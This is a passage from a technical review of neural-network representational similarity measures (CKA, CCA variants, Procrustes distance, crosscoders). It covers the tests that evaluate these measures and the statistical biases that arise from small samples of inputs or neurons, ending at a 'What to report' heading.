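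Crosscoders, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoid the separate matching step. A crosscoder can encode two models' activations on the same text as one shared list of features, then rebuild each model's activations from that list, using separate directions for each model. The models share a feature if its direction is sizeable in both, while a feature whose direction is close to zero in one model belongs mainly to the other. Researchers must train a new crosscoder for each set of models, whereas CKA requires no training.

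Some researchers motivated by AI safety used the older measures. Michael Lan did the SVCCA and RSA study during an internship at an AI safety lab, and he and his colleagues argue that features common to many models could help people find and control harmful representations. Others used different methods; Gurnee and colleagues, for example, looked for universal neurons by correlating neurons in pairs. Lan and colleagues also list crosscoders and "universal" sparse autoencoders as ways to capture individual features that models share. *SharedSAE* (2026) follows this approach, using one feature dictionary for several language models, and cites both SVCCA and crosscoders. Both approaches are in use side by side, but these examples are too few to show that safety researchers as a group have moved from one to the other.

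## Tests where the right answer is known

For most pairs of trained networks, researchers can't say in advance which representations should be more similar, so to test the measures they need cases where they can. Some researchers have matched corresponding layers across networks trained from different random seeds, and others have deliberately damaged or altered a representation.

### Matching layers across seeds

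Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple check. If two networks differ only in their random seed, a similarity measure should match each layer of the first to the layer at the same depth in the second. They tested this on ten 10-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, leaving out the output layer. With nine layers to choose from, guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

| Measure | Correct matches |
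|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 times the median distance | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, 0.4 times | 99.1% |
| RBF CKA, 0.2 times | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

PWCCA did no better than guessing. Mean CCA did far worse than guessing, which can only happen if some wrong layer regularly gets the highest score. Kornblith and colleagues also tried SVCCA with thresholds from 50% to 99% of the variance, and none revealed the order of the layers. Linear CKA is linear HSIC divided by a normalizing term, so most of CKA's success here comes from that division.

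The gap nearly disappeared in transformers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten translation models from different seeds and matched the 12 encoder sublayers between models. Every measure did much better than the roughly 8% expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from 36.9% for linear regression to 98.1% for RBF CKA, both on activations recorded after the skip connection. PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four recording points, in one case by 96.1% to 86.0%.

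The shape of the matrices probably explains part of the difference. With one row per image, the layers of the small convolutional networks range from 16,384 columns down to 64, and CCA scores tend to rise with width. The transformer's sublayers all have the same width, and with one row per token there are far more rows than columns. PWCCA can match layers when the matrices suit it, which the 99.3% and the 11.1% alone don't show.

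The check also assumes that layers at the same depth should be the most alike. This is plausible for networks with the same design and training data, but nobody has proved it. If two networks did the same work one layer apart, a good measure would fail the check. A bad measure could also pass, since a rule that used only a layer's depth would match every layer correctly but reveal nothing about the representations.

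### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding and colleagues argued that, besides matching correctly, a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity).

A first test of specificity compared five pairs of BERT models pretrained from different seeds. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model, so changing the seed had a larger effect than changing the depth. CKA did much better, with the other model's layer 7 closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Under Procrustes distance, layers of the same model had to be four or five steps apart before their distance exceeded the distance between seeds.

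The sensitivity test reversed the ranking. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. As they did so, they measured the altered layer's distance from the original and trained a probe on it to tell positive sentences from negative ones. They counted the change as detectable once the distance exceeded the average distance between models trained with different random seeds. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

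| Measure | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Removing components from the 768-neuron layer lowered the CKA score no more than changing the seed did until only about 23 components were left. By then the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Linear CKA gives extra weight to large components, so removing the small ones hardly changed the score, even though they held information about sentiment.

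The thresholds depend on the baseline as well as on the damage. Each measure has its own typical distance between seeds, and a smaller distance is easier to exceed. Relative to differences in depth, the distance between seeds was smaller under CKA than under the other two measures, yet CKA still required the most damage to exceed it.

### Scoring the measures against behaviour

Both tests rest on intuitions about which changes matter. Ding and colleagues replaced the intuitions with a general procedure that uses a network's measured performance as the standard:

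1. Collect a set of representations that vary in some way, such as in layer depth and seed.
2. Measure the performance *f* that goes with each one. This can be a probe's accuracy on that layer or the whole model's accuracy on unusual inputs.
3. Take the representation with the best performance, *A*, as the reference.
4. For every other representation *B*, compute the difference in performance, |*f*(*A*) − *f*(*B*)|, and the distance *d*(*A*, *B*) according to the measure being tested.
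5. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists.

A high correlation means that representations far from the best one, according to the measure, also perform much worse. The reference representation has to perform well because two poor models can make quite different mistakes, so they may be far apart even though their accuracies are equal.

Ding and colleagues applied the procedure to 30,480 cases. The table gives Spearman correlations for most of their tasks. The ResNet layers had more neurons than there were inputs, so PWCCA could not be computed for them.

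| What varies | Performance | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe, questions and answers | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe, sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | Probe, sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
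| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| ResNet: seed and layer | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| ResNet: seed | Corrupted photographs | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

CKA did best when the layers differed in depth, and PWCCA did best when components were missing. Procrustes distance came second in each of the first four rows, within 0.02 of the best score. Ding and colleagues recommend it for this consistency, and note that it is a classical method that the SVCCA and PWCCA papers did not mention. Its average over all the language tasks is only slightly higher, at 0.580 compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA, so its advantage is mainly that it doesn't fail badly on any of them.

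The fourth row suggests that a measure shouldn't always ignore the seed. It uses 100 BERT models that other researchers had fine-tuned from one pretrained model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models do about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranges from 0 to nearly 60% on misleading pairs, where the second sentence reuses the words of the first but doesn't follow from it. For example, "the cat chased the dog" doesn't imply "the dog chased the cat". Ding and colleagues computed the distances from ordinary sentences only, yet these still predicted which models would fail on the misleading pairs. A measure that treated all seeds as equivalent would therefore miss differences that matter for behaviour.

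None of the measures did well when the models differed in both pretraining seed and fine-tuning seed, or when ResNets trained from 100 seeds had to classify corrupted photographs. On the test with numbers, the correlations at most layers were not statistically significant. Ding and colleagues offer these tasks as a challenge set for future measures. They suggest that accuracy may have varied too little among these models to give a clear signal, or that two sources of randomness are harder to account for than one.

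A correlation well below 1 doesn't prove that a measure is bad, because two representations can differ in many ways that one accuracy figure doesn't reflect. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a handful of model variations and behaviours, and a different selection could favour a different measure.

### Moving part of the data

Trained networks rarely differ in only one known way, but a researcher who alters a representation directly knows exactly what has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) copied a layer's representation, moved the points for some of the inputs a distance *c* in one direction, and compared the copy with the original.

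They proved what happens to linear CKA as *c* grows. The move divides the inputs into two groups. Let *ρ* be the share of inputs in one group, *m* that group's mean activity in the original centered layer, and *s* the mean squared length of all the rows. Let *D* = (Σ*λ*ᵢ)² / Σ*λ*ᵢ², where the *λ*ᵢ are the variances of the principal components. *D* is an estimate of how many dimensions the layer really uses. The score then approaches

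*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) · ‖*m*‖²/*s* · √*D*.

When one group is moved very far away, almost all the variance in the copy comes from the gap between the groups. The copy's similarity table then shows little except which group each input belongs to, so CKA measures how much of the original geometry reflects that same division. In the limit, CKA doesn't depend on the direction of the move.

In the four-input example, suppose that b, c and d stay in place in a copy of *X* but input a moves very far away. Then *ρ* is 1/4, ‖*m*‖² and *s* are both 5, and *D* is 400/272, so CKA approaches 1/3 · 1 · 1.21, or 0.40. With more inputs the limit is much lower. If only one typical input out of 10,000 moves this way, in a layer that uses 100 dimensions, the limit is about 0.001. An outlier that both networks share raises CKA, as the fifth input did in the earlier example, but an outlier in only one of them can reduce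 it to almost zero. Normalized Procrustes distance is also sensitive to such an outlier, and would be close to its maximum of 2 in the 10,000-input example.

Such a change can leave the network's output the same. Movement in a given direction has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are perpendicular to that direction.

Davari and colleagues tested the result on artificial and real data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. Every point kept its position relative to the rest of its cube, but linear CKA soon fell below 0.2, as did RBF CKA at the wider bandwidths. RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance didn't change, because it depends only on very short distances. They then took a layer from a network trained on CIFAR-10 and moved one class in a direction that didn't cross the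 boundaries between classes. CKA fell to almost 0, although the same linear classifier labelled more than 90% of the images correctly in both versions. Moving a single image also lowered CKA, but only when they moved it a long way.

They also reshaped whole heatmaps of the similarity between layers. They took a trained network with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to keep its outputs the same while bringing its CKA heatmap close to a target they chose.

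| Target heatmap | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| First and last layers alike | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers alike | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers different | 85.4% | 84.3% |

Other targets were pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, and accuracy never fell below 85.3% for these. Davari and colleagues also made the heatmaps of wide ResNets match that of a narrow one, which removed the patterns typical of wide networks. This changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that a training penalty can prevent block structure without reducing accuracy.

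The networks were not given a method for reaching these targets. When Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all become alike, they saw that a set of images from one class had moved away from the rest, which is the kind of change the theorem describes.

The altered layers in these experiments do have a different geometry, so their low CKA scores are correct. But the experiments show that researchers can't infer from a heatmap how well a network works, or from unchanged accuracy that the heatmap is unchanged. Davari and colleagues write that they don't intend to discredit CKA, and that some of the changes they made may not occur in many applications. They advise the most caution when researchers don't know or control how a model was trained, as with many pretrained models that people download.

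### Similarity that comes from the inputs

A high score can also mislead when nobody has manipulated the network to produce it. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by separately adding strong random noise to every weight of a trained ResNet. On 20 photographs, the CKA between first layers was 0.99 for the two random networks, but only 0.95 for the trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on a similar dataset.

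The early layers of two networks can look similar because both networks were shown the same photographs. Two pictures with nearly the same pixels produce nearly the same activity in an early layer, whatever the weights are. Each network's table of similarities between pictures therefore resembles the table for the raw pixels, so the two networks' tables resemble each other. Cui and colleagues call the structure of the inputs a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate.

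Their correction subtracts the part of each table that the inputs predict. If *K* is a layer's table and *K*₀ is the same kind of table for the raw inputs, the corrected table is

*dK* = *K* − *αK*₀, with *α* = ⟨*K*₀, *K*⟩ / ⟨*K*₀, *K*₀⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries, so *α* is an ordinary regression coefficient. CKA needs tables without negative eigenvalues, so for CKA they also remove any negative eigenvalues that the subtraction creates. They use the same subtraction for RSA, with tables of distances and a Spearman correlation.

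In the four-input example, suppose the raw inputs form the square *M*, which one network squashes into the wide rectangle *X* and the other into the tall rectangle *Z*. In both cases *α* is 0.625. After the subtraction, the entry for inputs a and b is 3 for *X* and −3 for *Z*, and every other entry also has the opposite sign or is zero in both. The two networks therefore changed the square in exactly opposite ways, and the linear CKA of 0.47 between *X* and *Z* comes entirely from the square they started with.

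The correction lowered CKA from 0.99 to 0.43 for the two random ResNets and from 0.95 to 0.72 for the trained and fine-tuned pair, so the trained pair now had the higher score.

Cui and colleagues then repeated the comparison on a larger scale, pairing a ResNet trained on the ImageNet photographs with each of 50 trained on CIFAR-10. They checked how many of these pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. In the third and fourth of the network's eight blocks of layers, none of the 50 pairs did so with plain CKA, and all of them did with corrected CKA. Averaged over the eight blocks, the correction raised the share of such pairs from 0.24 to 0.50 for CKA and from 0.02 to 0.25 for RSA. The gain for CKA was smaller, from 0.41 to 0.51, when they made the random networks by shuffling a trained network's weights instead of using large random values.

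The correction had its largest effect when scores were compared across datasets. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian text, and computed CKA between each fine-tuned model and the original on text in that language. They expected less similarity for languages further from English, which made up the largest part of the model's original training data. They measured closeness to English by how hard it was for a classifier to tell the two languages apart. The rank correlation with this measure was −0.23 for plain CKA and 0.72 for corrected CKA. Plain CKA got the order partly backwards because the test sentences differed in structure between languages. In a similar experiment with photographs, clip art and sketches, the correction helped less, raising the correlation from 0.68 to 0.75.

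On a version of Ding and colleagues' challenge task that uses corrupted photographs, the correction raised the average correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145. So removing the confounder didn't make CKA a useful predictor of how a network handles unusual inputs.

Whether to remove the inputs' structure depends on the question. The two random networks arrange the 20 photographs in nearly the same way, and 0.99 correctly describes this. The score misleads only when someone takes it as evidence that the networks learned the same thing. A layer that copied its input perfectly would have an empty table after the correction, although its geometry is as well defined as any other layer's. Cui and colleagues say that plain CKA remains meaningful when all the comparisons use one kind of data, and the two versions then lead to similar conclusions. For example, both can match layers across seeds. They add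 that in some neuroscience applications the inputs' structure is part of what researchers want to study.

### Data optimized for a high score

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) tested what a high similarity score guarantees. They started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains, using five published datasets. As they did this, they trained decoders on the artificial data to read out information that the real recordings contain, such as whether the monkey had to attend to the colour or the motion of moving dots.

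For recordings from the frontal eye field, a region involved in eye movements, a score near 1 did not guarantee that the task information was present. CKA came close to its maximum while the decoder still did worse than on the real data. The same happened with linear regression without cross-validation, and with some versions of regression that used cross-validation and a penalty on large weights.

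The artificial data acquired the largest principal component of the recordings first. With CKA, the smaller components appeared only at very high scores. They appeared at much lower scores with an angular version of Procrustes distance, rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match. Cloos and colleagues derived how far each score falls when random noise of equal variance replaces one component. When two components carry 90% and 10% of the variance, replacing the smaller one lowers CKA only to 0.99 but lowers the angular Procrustes score to 0.71.

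They also optimized pairs of scores together to find which combinations are possible. For the frontal eye field recordings, Procrustes was the stricter measure in the sense that a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, while a high CKA score was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores.

These experiments did not produce a single cutoff for a "good" score. Cloos and colleagues looked for the score at which the artificial data held about 90% of the task information in the recordings. In one dataset, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 depending on the measure. For angular Procrustes, it was about 0.5 in one dataset and above 0.8 in another. A similarity of 0.8 between a model and a brain therefore doesn't show on its own whether the match is good.

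Cloos and colleagues trained recurrent networks of several designs on the monkeys' task and compared them with two sets of recordings. The choice of measure also changed which networks looked most like the brain, and whether they did better or worse than simple baselines made from the recordings themselves.

Noise optimized for a high score is an extreme case, and a network trained on a real task may seldom have a high CKA and no task information. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that the order in which components appear may also depend partly on the optimization method. But researchers who search many models for the highest brain score are also optimizing, though less directly, and the result shows that a high score doesn't rule out that the model they choose lacks task information.

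### Whether function is a fair standard

Defenders of these measures can reply that no single score was meant to capture function. Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to compare how two networks arrange the same inputs, and networks that arrange them differently can still support the same decisions. On this view, the score changed as it should when Davari and colleagues changed the geometry.

This reply works for cases where CKA falls although accuracy doesn't, but less well for cases where CKA stays high although information is lost. Deleting most of BERT's components also changes the geometry, so a reader would expect a measure of geometry to register it. The defender then has to add that linear CKA mainly measures the geometry of the largest components, which is true, but most papers claim more for CKA than that. Davari and colleagues observe that researchers often treat CKA as a stand-in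 for how similar and useful two networks' features are, and that they have used it to draw conclusions about transfer learning and why networks forget earlier tasks. Such conclusions also need a probe or a test of behaviour.

### Larger benchmarks

Most of these tests covered only a few measures on a few kinds of network. After surveying the field, Klabunde and colleagues built a broader benchmark, *ReSi* (2024). It applies six tests to 24 similarity measures, using models of language, images and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). The models cover 14 architectures and seven datasets, with ten seeds for each combination.

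Some of the benchmark's tests follow the same logic as Ding and colleagues' procedure, but compare all pairs of networks instead of using a single reference model. Networks trained from ten random seeds form 45 pairs. For each pair, the benchmark computes the similarity of the representations and a difference in behaviour, then correlates the two across all pairs. The difference can be the gap in accuracy or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two networks' predicted probabilities are. The divergence is more informative because two networks can have equal accuracy and still make different mistakes.

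No measure performs best on every test. *ReSi* presents its results as guidance on which measure to choose for a given domain, architecture or purpose. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) uses the ReSi benchmark to test new measures that compare whole networks instead of single layers, and describes performance as very task-dependent. The benchmark doesn't vary the preprocessing or the settings of each measure, which can change a score as much as the choice of measure does. It also doesn't compare models across types of data, such as a vision model with a language model.

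More recent tests instead check whether a measure can separate networks by how they were built. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tests how well four measures separate 35 vision models into four families of architecture, with some models trained with labels and some without. A good measure should give higher scores within a family than between families. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) applies the same kind of test to a wider set of measures. Measures that preserve the geometry of the representation or the tuning of individual neurons separated the families best. They also separated networks of the same architecture trained with labels from those trained without, particularly convolutional networks.

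Judging a measure by how well it separates families can conflict with judging it by how well it tracks behaviour. A measure separates families most cleanly if it treats networks that differ only in seed as nearly identical. But the BERT models that failed on misleading sentences differed from the successful ones only in their fine-tuning seed, so a measure chosen for separating families could fail to tell them apart.

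## Errors from too few inputs or neurons

Researchers compute similarity scores from a sample of inputs and, for brains, also a sample of neurons. If either sample is small, the usual formulas can give a badly wrong score, even when the measure suits the question. For example, two networks with nothing in common can have a CKA of 0.9.

### The chance level

Suppose two activation matrices each have *n* inputs and *p* neurons, and every entry is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The CKA computed from their Gram matrices *K* and *L* can be far from 0, even though the two activation matrices are unrelated.

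1. An input's dot product with itself is a sum of *p* squared random numbers, so it is close to *p*. The dot product of two different inputs is a sum of *p* products with random signs. It averages 0, and its square averages *p*.
2. The numerator of CKA adds up the products of matching entries of *K* and *L*. The *n* diagonal entries contribute about *p*² each, or *np*² in total. The other products average 0 because their signs are unrelated.
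3. The denominator needs the sum of the squared entries of each matrix. The diagonal again contributes *np*², and the roughly *n*² other entries contribute about *p* each. The total is *np*² + *n*²*p*, or *np*(*n* + *p*).
4. Dividing *np*² by *np*(*n* + *p*) gives *p*/(*n* + *p*).

The whole numerator comes from the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself. Centering changes the counts only slightly. If the two widths differ, the chance level is 1/√((1 + *n*/*p*₁)(1 + *n*/*p*₂)) (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*).

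CCA has a similar problem. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* writes CCA as the overlap between two spaces, each containing every weighted sum of one network's neurons. If each network's neurons fill *p* of the *n* − 1 available dimensions at random, the mean squared canonical correlation is about *p*/(*n* − 1), which reaches 1 when *p* is *n* − 1, in line with the theorem of Kornblith and colleagues.

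The table gives the chance levels for 900 neurons per network.

| Inputs | Linear CKA | Mean squared CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Neurons in real layers are correlated, which lowers the chance level of CKA. For *n* inputs, the same calculation gives a chance level of *D*/(*n* + *D*), where *D* is the effective number of dimensions from the theorem of Davari and colleagues. If 900 neurons have only 50 effective dimensions, the chance level is 0.33 for 100 inputs and 0.005 for 10,000. Using the number of neurons as *D* therefore gives the worst-case chance level, and a researcher has to estimate the actual level from the data.

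### Leaving out self-comparisons

Each diagonal entry of the similarity matrix is an input's dot product with itself. This is positive in every network, so it adds to the apparent agreement whether or not the networks agree. The matrix has *n* diagonal entries and *n*(*n* − 1) others, so the error shrinks as inputs are added. With few inputs, it is better to leave the diagonal out.

Deleting the diagonal after centering isn't enough, because each mean that centering subtracts already includes the input itself. Song, Smola and colleagues (2012), in *Feature Selection via Dependence Maximization*, used HSIC to choose the features of a dataset that depend most strongly on its labels, and their estimator of HSIC avoids both problems. Let *K̃* and *L̃* be the uncentered Gram matrices with zeros on their diagonals, *r*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ the sums of their *i*-th rows, and *R* and *S* the sums of all their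 entries. The estimate is

[ Σᵢⱼ *K̃*ᵢⱼ*L̃*ᵢⱼ + *RS*/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2 Σᵢ *r*ᵢ*s*ᵢ/(*n* − 2) ] / (*n*(*n* − 3)).

The second and third terms provide the centering without comparing any input with itself. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many random samples of inputs equals the true value. Debiased CKA uses this estimator for all three HSIC terms and can range from −1 to 1.

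For *X* and *Z* in the four-input example, the three terms are 28, 66.7 and 100, which combine to −5.3. For either matrix with itself, they are 172, 66.7 and 100, which combine to 138.7. Debiased CKA is therefore −5.3/138.7, or −0.04, whereas ordinary CKA was 0.47. The diagonal contributed 100 of the 128 in the ordinary numerator. But if 10,000 inputs were spread evenly over the same four corners, both versions would give 0.47. The low debiased score means four inputs are too few to establish any similarity, but it doesn't prove that the networks differ.

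### Shuffled brain scans

Brain studies often have few inputs and many measurements. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) examined how much this affects comparisons between brains and image classifiers. They used fMRI scans of three people viewing 720 photographs of objects and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of three people viewing 1,854. MEG records the brain's magnetic field from outside the head. The classifiers were ResNet18 and CORnet-S, which was designed to imitate the stages of the primate visual system.

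Murphy and colleagues computed each score with the brain data in the right order, with the rows shuffled so that photographs no longer matched responses, and with random numbers in place of the brain data. The table summarizes the results for the primary visual cortex (V1) in fMRI and for the sensors at the back of the head in MEG.

| Brain data | Ordinary CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | High | 0 |
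| Shuffled, fMRI or MEG | Rises through the network's layers | 0 |
| Right order, fMRI | Slightly above shuffled | Small but positive |
| Right order, MEG | Same as shuffled | 0 |

Ordinary CKA scores rise from early to later layers even when the data are shuffled, so a researcher who saw only those scores could wrongly conclude that later layers resemble the brain more. With debiased CKA, Murphy and colleagues recovered a pattern known from earlier work, in which early visual regions match the lower layers best and later regions match the upper ones. They don't rule out a similarity between MEG and the classifiers, since cleaner or more plentiful recordings might reveal one.

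The number of voxels also distorts comparisons between brain regions. V1 had 997 voxels on average, while a face-selective region in the left hemisphere had 112. With 720 photographs, two random matrices would have a CKA of 0.58 if both had 997 columns and 0.13 if both had 112, so a ranking of regions by ordinary CKA partly reflects how many voxels they have.

Under ordinary CKA, shuffled brain scans scored differently from random numbers. Murphy and colleagues suggest that this is because ordinary CKA responds to a general structure that all brain data share. A simpler explanation is that the chance levels differ, because shuffled scans have a lower effective dimension than random numbers. Shuffling the rows leaves the variances of the principal components unchanged, so shuffled scans keep the effective dimension of real ones.

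### Too few neurons

Removing self-comparisons of inputs doesn't correct for a small sample of neurons. This limitation matters most in brain recordings, where electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the cells in a region, but it also affects studies that compare a random subset of a network's channels.

The reason is a second kind of self-comparison. For a linear kernel, HSIC adds up the squared covariances of pairs of neurons. Each pair in CKA's numerator has one neuron from each network, but in the denominator both neurons come from the same network, so *p* of the *p*² pairs match a neuron with itself. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which tends to be large, so these pairs inflate the denominator and lower the score, no matter how many inputs are used.

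Chun and colleagues estimate the size of the error for neurons of equal variance. On average, debiased CKA is about the true value divided by

√( (1 + (*D*₁ − 1)/*p*₁)(1 + (*D*₂ − 1)/*p*₂) ),

where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the effective dimensions of the two full populations. If two identical populations use 300 dimensions and a researcher records 200 neurons from each, the score will be about 0.40 when it should be 1.

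Random matrices cannot reveal this error because their true score is 0, and dividing that score leaves it at 0. Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA stays at 0 for random matrices of any width, and took this as evidence that the number of neurons no longer matters. Chun and colleagues object that this conclusion holds only for unrelated representations.

The score of 0.9 for random matrices with 100 inputs and 900 neurons could be too high or too low. If the 900 neurons are the whole of each network, the score would fall to 0 with enough inputs, so 0.9 is far too high. But Xiong and colleagues point out that the neurons could be samples from two unlimited populations in which all pairs of inputs are equally dissimilar. The populations then have identical geometry on those 100 inputs, so the true score is 1 and 0.9 is too low. A researcher has to decide what the inputs and neurons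 are samples of before calling a score biased.

Chun and colleagues' estimator also leaves out each neuron's comparison with itself. They tested it on recordings from two macaques viewing thousands of natural photographs, with about a thousand electrodes per animal across V1 and two later visual areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). They compared two separate sets of electrodes from the same region of one animal, for which the correct CKA is 1 on average. Ordinary and input-corrected CKA were well below 1 and changed with the number of electrodes, while the new estimate was close to 1 even with few electrodes.

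Between the two monkeys, the corrected score was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. ResNet18 and CORnet-S also matched IT less well than V1, by a similar factor. Relative to the scores between monkeys, the networks were about equally close to all three regions, so their lower IT scores do not by themselves show that they fail to model the later stages of vision. In V4 and IT, the uncorrected scores were still changing when Chun and colleagues used all their electrodes.

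*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* explains the same loss through principal components. The largest components of a small sample of neurons point in nearly the same directions as those of the full population, but the smaller ones mix so much that they barely resemble the originals. In the simplest case, where one component has a larger variance than the rest and the rest are equal, that component remains detectable in the sample only if its variance exceeds a threshold that depends on the ratio of inputs to neurons.

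This mixing can reverse a ranking. In a simulation with 200 inputs and 30 neurons, one model shared the three largest components of an artificial "brain" and another shared the next three. By SVCCA, the second model was more similar to the full population, but the first scored higher in the sample. Ordinary shrinkage in CKA is less likely to change rankings. If several fully recorded models are compared with one brain recording, the missing neurons multiply all their debiased scores by about the same factor, so the models' order should stay the same on average.

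The paper also proposes a correction, which assumes that the variances of the components follow a power law, estimates how quickly they decline, and works out how far the sample has mixed the components. In simulations, the correction brought the estimate close to the true value of 1 with about 20 neurons. When the paper applied it to 20 of 103 neurons recorded from V2, another early visual area, the scores of the tested models rose. Nobody knows the true scores for V2, so this test can't show whether the increases were the right size.

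### Centered kernel distance

Chun and colleagues' estimator is unbiased for HSIC, but the division in CKA brings back some bias. To prove that no estimator can remove it entirely, Xiong and colleagues imagine a network whose neurons all respond to inputs in one pattern, and a second network where each neuron has that pattern with probability *q* and otherwise has an uncorrelated one. The true CKA is

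*q* / √(2*q*² − 2*q* + 1).

A researcher who records some neurons from the second network learns about *q* only from how many have the first pattern. That number follows a binomial distribution, so the average of any estimate is a polynomial in *q*. The formula for CKA isn't a polynomial, so no estimator of CKA can be unbiased over any range of *q*. For example, when *q* is ½, the true CKA is 0.71, but with plenty of inputs and one recorded neuron, the ordinary score is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 0.5. The same argument rules out an unbiased estimator of squared Procrustes distance.

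Xiong and colleagues therefore study a quantity without the division, which they call centered kernel distance (CKD):

CKD² = HSIC(*K*, *K*) + HSIC(*L*, *L*) − 2 HSIC(*K*, *L*).

For this distance, each Gram matrix is first divided by the number of neurons in its network. The distance is 0 when the two geometries are identical, and it obeys the triangle inequality. The squared distance has an unbiased estimator. It uses Song and colleagues' correction for the term between networks and Chun and colleagues' correction for the other two terms.

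However, CKD depends on the overall size of the activations. In the four-input example, averaging over all 16 entries without correcting for bias gives a squared distance between *X* and *Z* of 4.25 + 4.25 − 2 · 2 = 4.5. Doubling every activation in *Z* raises this distance to 56.25, while CKA stays at 0.47. Xiong and colleagues consider the lack of normalization a limitation and don't recommend CKD over other measures in general.

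Their main theorem bounds how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. With *n* inputs and *p*₁ and *p*₂ neurons, let *ε* = 1/*n* + 1/*p*₁ + 1/*p*₂. Then

variance < *C* · (CKD² · *ε* + *ε*²),

where *C* depends on how far individual neurons' responses stray from their own averages. When the two representations are nearly identical, the first term almost vanishes and the error shrinks faster as the samples grow.

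The number of dimensions of the input space doesn't appear in *ε*, even though natural images vary in many ways. CKD is an average over random inputs and neurons, and an average can be accurate even if the sample covers very little of the space, much as an opinion poll can be accurate in a large country. Learning a single neuron's response to every possible image, by contrast, would take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension.

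The proof treats the estimate as an average over small groups, each made up of four inputs and two neurons from each network. Two groups can have correlated errors only if they share a member. They share an input with probability about 16/*n* and a neuron from a given network with probability about 4/*p*, and neither probability depends on the dimension. The constant *C* could still grow with dimension, but it is bounded if the responses are, as real neurons' firing rates must be.

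Xiong and colleagues found that the error fell at the rate the theorem predicts in random one-layer networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 input dimensions, in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and in recordings from V1, V4 and IT in two macaques. The trained networks gave similar results whether the test images came from ImageNet or showed objects on white backgrounds. The variance of CKA did not follow a consistent pattern.

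With 100 inputs and 100 neurons from each system, *ε* in the bound is 0.03. Increasing the inputs to 10,000 lowers it only to 0.0201, while doubling both the inputs and the neurons from each system halves it. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise keeping the numbers of inputs and neurons about equal, unless one is much easier to increase. When they compared six brain regions and four networks at once, balanced samples recovered the order of the distances about as well as unbalanced samples with either ten times as many inputs or ten times as many neurons, and sometimes better.

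CKD also recovered its full-sample order better than CKA recovered its own, especially from small samples. Part of this advantage may come from differences in overall scale, which CKA discards.

How many times to show each picture during a brain recording depends on the noise. If the noise is independent from neuron to neuron, one showing is enough for an unbiased estimate. If neurons fluctuate together, one showing gives a biased estimate, and adding more pictures or neurons will not remove the bias. Showing each picture twice removes it, provided that the estimator only multiplies responses of different neurons from different showings. The second showing takes time that could have gone to a new picture, so it is worthwhile mainly when shared noise is strong.

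### What to report

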